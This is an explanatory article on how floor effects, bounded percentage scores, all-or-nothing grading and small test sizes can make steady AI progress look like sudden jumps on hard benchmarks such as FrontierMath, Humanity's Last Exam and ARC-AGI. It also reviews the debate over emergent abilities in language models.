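# Floor effects in new, hard AI benchmarks and apparent sudden jumps in capability

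## Benchmarks that start near zero

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models, mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming or biology, and the score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. In recent years, the makers of several prominent benchmarks have chosen questions so hard that the best score any model had at publication was a few percent or less. Scores on these benchmarks have often risen steeply within a year or two, which can make it seem that AI suddenly became much more capable.

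That conclusion may sometimes be right, but on a very hard test, improvement can also go unrecorded for a long time and then show up all at once. Psychologists and education researchers saw this problem with human test-takers long before anyone tested a language model, and its vocabulary comes from them.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that test takers of different ability all score near the minimum, which hides differences between them and any gains they make. A ceiling effect is the same loss of information near the maximum score.

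School fitness tests that count pull-ups have a floor. A child who can barely hang from the bar scores zero, and so does a child who can pull herself up until her eyes are level with it. Suppose the weaker child trains all winter and gets to eye level. She is much stronger, but her score is still zero. After a few more weeks of the same training she can do one pull-up, and soon after, four. Someone who saw only her scores would think she had made all her progress in those last few weeks.

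Her strength corresponds to underlying ability, which a score should reflect. People infer this ability from scores and never observe it directly.

 The strength matters and the count of pull-ups is only a sign of it.

In *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, Zhu and Gonzalez (2017) reanalyze data on 252 low-income Mexican-American preschool children from a randomized trial of a shared-reading program meant to build English vocabulary. The trial used two standard American vocabulary tests. Both work well on the population for which their publishers set the norms, but so many children in this sample scored near the floor that it was hard to distinguish vocabulary growth in the program group from growth in the control group.

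In the recommended statistical model, y* is a child's underlying ability and *l* is the lowest score the test can record. The recorded score equals y* when y* is above *l*, and equals *l* otherwise. Two children with different values of y* below *l* get the same score, and a child whose y* rises without reaching *l* shows no gain. In simulations, analyses that ignored the floor gave biased estimates and misleading significance tests. Floor effects also depend on who takes the test, and the same vocabulary test can have a severe floor effect in one group of children and almost none in another.

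So a flat score is weak evidence that nothing changed. It can be hard to settle whether a floor or ceiling effect is responsible. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes a dispute over this in psychology. In 2008 Schnall reported that people who had just seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no such difference. Schnall objected that many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating, which left no room for a difference to appear. Other researchers reanalyzed the data in half a dozen ways, and one estimated by simulation that the replication still had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting the original effect. In Šimkovic and Träuble's own simulations, bias and uncertainty generally grew as scores clustered closer to a limit, but some wrong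 inferences became more certain as they became more biased.

### Why makers wanted low scores

AI researchers began building benchmarks on which models score near zero because models were close to the maximum score on older ones. Three of the standard tests of the early 2020s were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). By late 2024 the best models scored above 90% on all three, as reported in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) for GSM8K and MATH and in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) for MMLU.

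A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models because they all score near its upper limit. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured how common this is across 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated.

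Their index can also be high when scores are near zero. They take the uncertainty of a score *s* on a test of *n* questions to be the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93% give an index of 0.89. A best score of 2% and a fifth-best of 0.5% give 0.75, which still counts as high. Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for when the top models score close together but well below a benchmark's ceiling. They note that a stagnant benchmark may begin to separate models again after developers change how they build them. One of their examples is the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering.

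A launch score near zero appeals to benchmark makers because it leaves almost the whole scale free to measure progress. Phan and colleagues give this as their reason for writing a harder exam. If the best model already scores 90%, all future progress has to fit into the last ten points, and some of those points may be questions with faulty answer keys. Keeping the questions secret does not seem to be a substitute for making them harder, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private.

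Developers have also moved away from older benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the leading models whose developers report no score on MMLU or MATH-500, a subset of MATH. It rightly cautions that a developer may leave out a test because of cost or positioning.

Three of the harder replacements come up again and again in arguments about sudden progress:

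- FrontierMath, which the research organization Epoch AI announced in November 2024, consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and none of the six models tested at launch solved more than 2% of them.
- Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and the best launch score on the full set was 8.0%.
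- ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019, requires the taker to work out unstated rules, and early scores were 0% for the language model GPT-3 on the first version, 3.0% for the best models on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and under 1% for leading models on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

A low score means something different on ARC-AGI than on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, where few people could do well. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve every environment in the newest version. The foundation wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, so it writes a new version when models close the old gap. A new version is therefore, almost by definition, one on which models score near zero at launch. The organizers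 of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that existing models could answer, so Phan and colleagues call its low scores "partially by design".

Benchmarks that leave this much room for improvement also produce floor effects. Phan and colleagues warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress on their exam. One reason is that about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8% of the total, more than some of the models scored at launch. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats accuracies below 5% as mostly noise. By that standard, every model on the first ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard was at the floor, and their ranking carried little information.

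As with the vocabulary tests, a benchmark can have a floor effect for some test-takers and a usable scale for others. In the first public ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the winning program scored 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, scored above 1%.

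### Three meanings of "jump"

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0% in May 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it had reached 84.6% by early 2026. Most people would call that a jump. People can use the word to make three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The plainest claim is that a score rose quickly. Here that is a matter of record.

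A stronger claim is that ability rises abruptly with model size or training, so that a somewhat larger model can do something that smaller models in the same family could not do at all. This claim is the subject of the dispute over emergent abilities, defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The claim does not depend on when the models were trained, so a researcher could test it on a family of models that all finished training in the same week.

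News of a benchmark record usually suggests that ability rose quickly in calendar time. This can be true even if ability grows smoothly with scale, because developers may enlarge their models or improve their training methods very fast. Conversely, an ability that climbs sharply over some range of model sizes could take years to appear if developers moved slowly through that range. Showing that an ability is not emergent therefore does not show that progress has been slow.

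When a benchmark has a floor, a flat stretch of scores followed by a climb can mean either that ability was growing all along below what the test could measure, or that it was missing and then arrived. ARC-AGI's creators favor the second explanation for its scores. Chollet and colleagues took the weak results of ever-larger language models on the first version as a sign that progress toward general intelligence had stalled from 2020 to early 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation later credited the benchmark with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models. The foundation also believes that training on large numbers of similar puzzles has inflated later scores, which can also produce a steep curve.

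Several kinds of evidence can help separate how much of a score's steep rise comes from the measurement and how much from the models. Researchers can calculate how sharply a percentage score could rise under steady improvement, given an assumed curve (usually the S-shaped logistic curve) that converts ability into scores, but the calculation can't show that the improvement was steady. Controlled experiments from the emergence dispute come closer to separating the two, because researchers can hold the models fixed and change only the measure. The histories of FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI are messier, but they concern the rises that people actually argue about. Statistical scales that combine many benchmarks can show how models were doing on easier tests while their scores on the hard ones were near zero. Forecasts from those months help show whether anyone expected the rise,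 since even a smooth rise can surprise nearly everyone.

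## How steady improvement produces a sudden rise in a bounded score

A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, but the ability behind it has no such limits, so any rule that converts ability into a percentage has to flatten out at both ends. Models that improve at a constant pace will therefore gain few points at first, then many, then few again. How abrupt the middle rise looks depends on how similar the problems are, how many there are, how graders mark long solutions, and how often people run the test.

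### The item response formula

Researchers who design exams for people have used such a rule since the 1950s. It belongs to item response theory, which gives every question (an "item") its own curve linking a taker's ability to the chance of a right answer. In its fullest common form the rule is:

chance of success = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so only the gap between them matters. When they are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance of success is halfway between c and d. As ability falls far below difficulty, the exponential becomes very large and the chance approaches c. As ability rises far above difficulty, the exponential approaches 0 and the chance approaches d.

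The guessing floor, c, is the chance that someone with no relevant ability gets the question right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a question with five answer options, where c is 1/5. The paper uses a public leaderboard whose software picks the option letter to which a model assigns the highest probability, so the model never leaves a question blank, even when it is guessing. When the answer is a long exact number, c is close to zero.

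The upper limit, d, is below 1 if even very able test takers sometimes miss the question. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) traces the guessing floor to Birnbaum in 1957 and the upper limit to Barton and Lord in 1981. Barton and Lord rescored thousands of students' exams with d lowered to 0.99 and then 0.98, and found no practical difference. Later researchers revived the idea because a careless slip on an easy question can badly lower a strong student's estimated ability, as *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* explains. On AI benchmarks, errors in the answer key also lower d, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

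The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises when ability is near the difficulty. Halfway up the curve, one extra unit of ability adds about a × (d − c)/4 to the chance of success. With a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, that is about 25 percentage points.

Language models seem to fit the simple version (c = 0, d = 1) reasonably well, at least on some tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats models as test takers and safe responses as correct answers. Under a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, adding a guessing floor (c) improved the fit on only one benchmark, and adding an upper limit (d) as well improved it on none. Multiple-choice exams may still need a guessing floor.

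The same formula can describe a whole benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, and model the score as the logistic function of slope × (capability − difficulty). They reason that scores should rise roughly in line with capability unless the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for the model, and the S-shaped curve is a smooth version of this pattern. They acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do.

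### Four years of steady progress

With c = 0 and d = 1, the formula rearranges into a straight line:

ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = a × (ability − difficulty)

The left side is the log-odds, which has no floor or ceiling. It is 0 at a score of 50%, about −4 at 2% and about +4 at 98%.

Suppose a new benchmark has a slope of 1 and the best model at launch is four units below its difficulty. Suppose also that the best model's ability rises by exactly one unit every half-year. Each half-year then multiplies the odds of success by 2.72. Over four years, the half-yearly scores run:

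2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98%

The score rises 3 points in the first half-year and 23 points in each of the half-years just before and after the midpoint, even though the models improve equally in all three. At the midpoint the score climbs about fourteen times as fast as at launch, purely because of where the models are on the curve.

Near the floor, ratios show the pace of improvement better than points do. The early scores more than double every half-year, and going from 2% to 5% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 73%. Near the top, the share of failures more than halves every half-year, but progress measured in points appears to slow, with gains falling from 15 to 7 to 3 per half-year.

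Now suppose evaluators test only every second model. The same history becomes:

2, 12, 50, 88, 98%

The score now rises by 38 points from one test to the next, twice in a row. Evaluators who tested only at launch and three years later would have reported a rise from 2% to 88%, with no intermediate scores.

Gaps in model size can mislead in the same way as gaps in time. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) lists testing too few large models among the reasons an ability can seem to appear suddenly. At the time of the paper's experiments, outsiders could query four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the next. A well-known jump in three-digit addition, from 8% to 80% in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also spans a more than thirteenfold increase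 in size.

### Problems of similar difficulty

A benchmark's score is the average of its problems' curves. If every problem is equally difficult, the average is as steep as each curve. If the difficulties differ, models start solving the easy problems earlier than the hard ones, so the score rises more gradually.

Take the same models as before, but let the problems' difficulties range evenly from four units below the old difficulty to four units above it. The half-yearly scores become:

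9, 16, 27, 38, 50, 62, 73, 84, 91%

No half-year now adds more than 12 points. The launch score is 9% instead of 2%, because the benchmark includes some problems that the first model has a fair chance of solving. The scores show no sudden jump, although the models are identical to those in the first example.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability and fails every problem above it. Its score is then the share of problems that are easier than its ability. As the model improves, its score climbs gradually if the problems' difficulties are spread out, but if the problems are all equally hard, the score jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as the model's ability passes that difficulty.

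For this reason, Ho and colleagues treat a benchmark's slope as a measure of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Makers of hard benchmarks often narrow that variation by rejecting questions that current models can answer. The remaining questions could still vary greatly in difficulty, so a low launch score doesn't guarantee a steep rise later.

### Three benchmarks and one line

Suppose the original benchmark, A, is joined by benchmark B, which is four units harder than A, and benchmark C, which is four units harder than B. The makers release each benchmark when the best model's ability is four units below its difficulty. Ability still rises by two units a year, so B appears in year 2 and C in year 4.

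| Year | Ability relative to A's difficulty | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | | |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% | |
| 3 | +2 | 88% | 12% | |
| 4 | +4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | +6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | +8 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| 7 | +10 | 100% | 99.8% | 88% |
| 8 | +12 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount each year, but each of the three scores rises sharply at a different time. In year 4, the same model scores 98% on A, 50% on B and 2% on C. Commentators could cite A as proof that AI has mastered the subject, or C as proof that it has barely started.

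The launch dates also affect what the record shows. If B had existed in year 0, the best model would have solved about one problem in 3,000, which on a test of a few hundred problems almost always means a score of zero. The score would have stayed at or near zero for most of the next two years before rising quickly. Because B launched in year 2, its chart leaves out most of that flat stretch.

Ho and colleagues illustrate the flat stretch with the language models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath although GPT-2 is much more capable. In a plain-language account of the same work, Epoch AI notes that researchers can compare models only in the middle of the curve, and that fast-improving models do not stay there long.

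A run of quickly saturated benchmarks is therefore ambiguous evidence that progress is accelerating. If the makers had spaced A, B and C two units apart instead of four, and still released each one when the best model was four units short, the benchmarks would have been released, and later saturated, one year apart instead of two. Scores on each would still have taken four years to rise from 2% to 98%, and the models would have improved at the same rate. Ho and colleagues make this point about real benchmarks, whose slopes and relative difficulties nobody knows in advance.

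### Long solutions with all-or-nothing scoring

The discussion so far has treated each problem as a single event that a model gets right or wrong. But many hard problems need a long chain of correct steps, and graders often check only the final answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for the hardest group of FrontierMath problems, states that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

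Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right with chance p, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of full credit is then p to the 20th power, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.7, 12% at 0.9, and 36% at 0.95. A model that gets 70% of the steps right therefore scores near zero, and its score barely rises until it makes few mistakes. Raising step accuracy by 5 points, from 0.9 to 0.95, then adds 24 points to the score.

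*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success, *s*. The length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the model's step accuracy. For a 50% chance of success, a model with 90% step accuracy can manage about 7 steps, one with 95% about 14 and one with 99% about 69.

Their formula shows how the same models can seem to stall on one test and surge on another. Imagine five successive models, each able to finish tasks twice as long as the last. On a test of single steps they score:

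84, 92, 96, 98, 99%

On all-or-nothing problems of 20 steps they score:

3, 18, 42, 65, 81%

Someone with only the single-step results might conclude that progress was running out.

Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same curve from how language models learn. A model writes one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) at a time. Training lowers the model's loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Across many model families, average loss falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting a token right is roughly exp(−loss), so the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly exp(−L × loss). The figures for the five models above follow from this formula if the answer has 20 tokens and each model has half the loss of the one before.

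Converting the 20-step scores to log-odds does not give a straight line. The log-odds rise by 1.9, 1.2, 0.9 and then 0.8, which looks like a slowdown even though the loss halves every time. Whether progress counts as steady therefore depends partly on which quantity one treats as the ability.

The power law also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model never repairs a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but find that the approximation reproduces the general pattern. Sinha and colleagues tested accuracy over many steps by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If it had stayed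 99% accurate on each turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the models made. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text also mattered. Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate.

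The formula therefore overestimates the score of a model whose mistakes lead to further mistakes, and underestimates the score of one that goes back and corrects itself. It can also obscure a real change in the models. Without intermediate reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps of the running-total task in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. The formula would give the same jump if a constant step accuracy rose far enough, but in this case the developers had changed how the model works through a problem.

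### Small tests near zero

Expert-level problems are expensive, so hard benchmarks tend to be small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a legal benchmark of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. The original Tier 4 of FrontierMath had 50 problems, and Epoch AI scored models on the 48 it kept private. Each of those was worth about two percentage points, so no model could score between 0% and 2%.

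A model that solves none of the 48 problems may still have a true success rate above zero. If *q* is its average chance of solving problems of this kind, the chance of missing all 48 is (1 − *q*)⁴⁸, which is 62% when *q* is 1% and 38% when *q* is 2%. That chance falls to the conventional 5% cutoff only when *q* reaches about 6%, so a score of zero is compatible with any true rate from 0% to about 6%.

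A shortcut for this calculation is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/48, or 6.25%. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero cases that a treatment is harmless. By the same rule, lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 problems, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

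The uncertainty is larger on the log-odds scale than the range 0 to 6% makes it seem. Models with true rates of 0.1% and 6% could both score zero, even though they are about four units apart, which is two years of progress in the worked example.

The error bars usually reported with benchmark scores are least reliable when the score is near zero. The usual standard error, the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* for a score *s* on *n* problems, is zero when the score is zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and found that intervals built this way were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For a score of zero out of 48, the upper end of both is a little over 7%. This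 is slightly above the 6% calculated earlier because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Epoch AI lists the model Grok 4 at 2% (±2%) on the 48 problems, which means it solved one. The Wilson interval for one out of 48 runs from 0.4% to 11%. Technical errors also interrupted eight of Grok 4's attempts, and such attempts generally counted as wrong under Epoch AI's procedure.

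Results vary even when the model stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs but eight different problems overall, including two solved only in the first run and two only in the second. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of one group of 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, a difference that was not statistically significant. A revision in June 2026 reduced the set to 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. With 41 private problems, a score of zero is compatible with a true solve rate of up to 7%.

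Such coarse scores can make a smooth rise look like a standstill followed by a breakthrough. Suppose the best model's true rate is 0.25%, 0.7% and 1.8% in three successive half-years, rising by one unit each time as in the worked example. There is about a 27% chance that all three models score zero on 48 problems. On average, the next four models would solve about 2, 6, 13 and 24.

### Steady progress as an assumption

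These examples show that steady progress can produce a jump in the score, but they don't show that progress actually was steady. Suppose ability had not moved for eighteen months after benchmark A's launch and had then risen by four units in half a year. Anyone who tested models only at launch and two years later would have seen 2% and then 50%, exactly as in the steady case. More frequent testing would have distinguished the two cases, because after a year the steadily improving models score 12% and the stalled ones still score 2%. Even frequent testing may not help when models are further below the benchmark's difficulty. On a 48-problem test, a model that climbs from seven units below the difficulty to five units below it will probably score zero throughout, and so will one that doesn't improve.

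Steepness is just as ambiguous, because scores from a single benchmark can be used to estimate only the slope multiplied by the pace of improvement. If benchmark A's slope were 2 instead of 1, its score would go from 2% to 98% in two years instead of four. The same would happen if the slope stayed at 1 and the models improved twice as fast. ARC-AGI-2's rise from 3.0% to 84.6% is about 5.2 units of log-odds in less than a year, compared with two a year in the worked example. That rise alone could mean very fast improvement or a set of puzzles that become solvable at about the same level of ability. Ho and colleagues have the same problem when fitting their formula. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so they fix one benchmark's slope and measure everything else against it. This works only because many of the same models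 were tested on several of the benchmarks.

Real scores do not always follow the S-shape either. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to the best scores over time on five benchmarks. A logistic curve fitted best on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A straight line fitted best on GSM8K and MATH, which is consistent with the item response formula because scores on a benchmark with widely spread difficulties rise almost in a straight line through the middle. On the programming test HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that leaves the floor faster than it approaches the ceiling. All-or-nothing scoring produces the same shape when loss falls by a constant factor per year, but the fit is hardly evidence for that explanation because it put HumanEval's ceiling at an impossible 104%. Each benchmark had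 only seven to ten data points, and on three of the five the rival curves fitted almost as well.

There is also some direct evidence against a constant pace. When Ho and colleagues allowed the best models' rate of improvement to change once, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. On a single benchmark released that spring, doubling the pace of improvement would have produced the same curve as doubling the benchmark's slope.

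## Emergent abilities and the effect of changing the metric

In 2022, researchers began to dispute whether language models really acquire some abilities suddenly as they get larger. To test this, they scored the same models' answers with different metrics.

### The abilities in dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, which became the standard definition. Scores stay near chance until models reach some size and then rise well above chance, so a trend line through the small models' scores would be flat.

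Most of their evidence came from results that other researchers had already published for model families such as OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it, on a logarithmic scale. In most of the tests, the prompt included one or more solved examples, and the models had no extra training on the task.

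Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases. BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

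A third case shows how easily people misread a floor. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

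The size at which an ability appeared also varied between model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

Wei and colleagues also suspected that the scoring might explain the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, they compared the LaMDA models' error rates with their loss on the correct answers. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored near chance, but the larger ones had lower loss, so they were improving in a way that the scores did not measure. Wei and colleagues still thought that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation. Some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tasks, where models do not have to write a long answer that a single mistake would make wrong. Three tasks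 with written answers also showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit.

### Marking the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps in capability came mainly from metrics such as all-or-nothing scoring, not from the models. They tested this on four versions of GPT-3 with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers.

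When the researchers gave credit only for exact answers, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If every digit is a token and the correct answer is 9724, an answer of 9731 has a distance of two. Under this metric, the models improved gradually with size. Since the outputs were the same, the difference came entirely from the scoring.

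In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, makes a related objection using the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answers 2724 and 9723 are each one edit away from the correct sum, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. Edit distance therefore scores them equally, which makes it a poor measure of arithmetic.

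Edit distance could improve gradually even if the ability to add arrived suddenly. A model could reduce its edit distance by learning how long sums usually are, or by getting the last digit right, which requires no carrying. Small models might learn such shortcuts while only the largest learn to add. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that they never needed edit distance to be useful, only to show that something improved smoothly while the exact score was near zero, but what improved might not have been the ability to add.

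### A larger test

Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted that the small models' exact scores were not really zero, and generated more questions to check. On the larger test, all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, as expected if a model had to get every digit right separately.

A made-up example separates the effect of test length from the effect of the metric. Suppose five models answer questions with five-digit answers, and a given model is equally likely to get each digit right, independently of the other digits.

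| Chance of getting a digit right | Average wrong digits | True exact score | Expected correct out of 50 | Expected correct out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.75 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 10 |
| 40% | 3 | 1% | 0.5 | 102 |
| 60% | 2 | 8% | 4 | 778 |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 16 | 3,277 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 39 | 7,738 |

On a 50-question test, the first two models would probably both score zero, even though the second is about ten times as likely to get an answer exactly right. This is a floor effect, and a longer test removes it. The climb from 8% to 77% comes from the shape of the metric, so adding questions would not flatten it. The lack of partial credit contributes to this climb and also to the floor effect, because it makes the weak models' true scores too low for a short test to detect.

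Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues point out that accuracy on the longer answers still rose from under 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest, and they see no evidence that the jump disappeared.

They are right about the size of the jump. But Wei and colleagues made two claims about emergent abilities, that they appear sharply and that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. The larger test bears mostly on the second claim. If small models score 0.1% and 1% instead of zero, a researcher can extrapolate a trend, even if it leads to a steep rise. The extrapolation might not have been accurate, though. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the match between their formula and the data as qualitative,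 and with only four models, many different curves would fit.

### Which BIG-bench metrics show jumps

Two arithmetic tasks can't show how common the problem is. In 2023 outsiders couldn't query most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-bench results instead. They reasoned that the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if models really acquire abilities suddenly, but mostly under a few metrics if the choice of metric creates them.

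To find candidates, they used an "emergence score" that BIG-bench's creators had proposed. It divides the difference between a family's best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). The result is negative if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labeled by hand, the number was four, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases:

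- Multiple Choice Grade gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise.
- Exact String Match gives 1 if the output is identical to the target text, and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is less impressive if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, because most of the emergent tasks would then use them too. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and that jumps under one metric were usually missing under the others.

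Berti and colleagues instead object to the cutoff. They say Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, and they suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, which looks like a jump but has an emergence score of only 8.5, below even the looser cutoff of 20.

The emergence score is very sensitive to floors. Four models that score 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 50% get an emergence score of 490, although their largest jump is smaller than the one in Berti and colleagues' example. The score is high because the first three results are so close together that the typical change is only 0.1 percentage points. A high emergence score can therefore mean little more than that several small models scored near the floor.

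Schaeffer and colleagues also raise a selection problem. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (they put it at around a million), and with so many, a few would probably show a jump by chance.

### Multiple-choice questions and their wrong options

A model can answer a multiple-choice question without getting a long string of tokens right, so the jump here comes from a threshold instead. Multiple Choice Grade gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. Suppose that, on a question with two options, four successively larger models give the correct option probabilities of 40, 45, 49 and 52%. Their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between that probability and 1, improves with each model, from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.23 (lower is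 better).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines the reported ability at a given scale as the probability that a continuous hidden score exceeds a threshold. That probability can rise steeply even if the hidden score changes slowly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the switch to the Brier score on LaMDA, whose BIG-bench outputs were public. They picked tasks that showed a jump under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared with the new metric. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test and note that one, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

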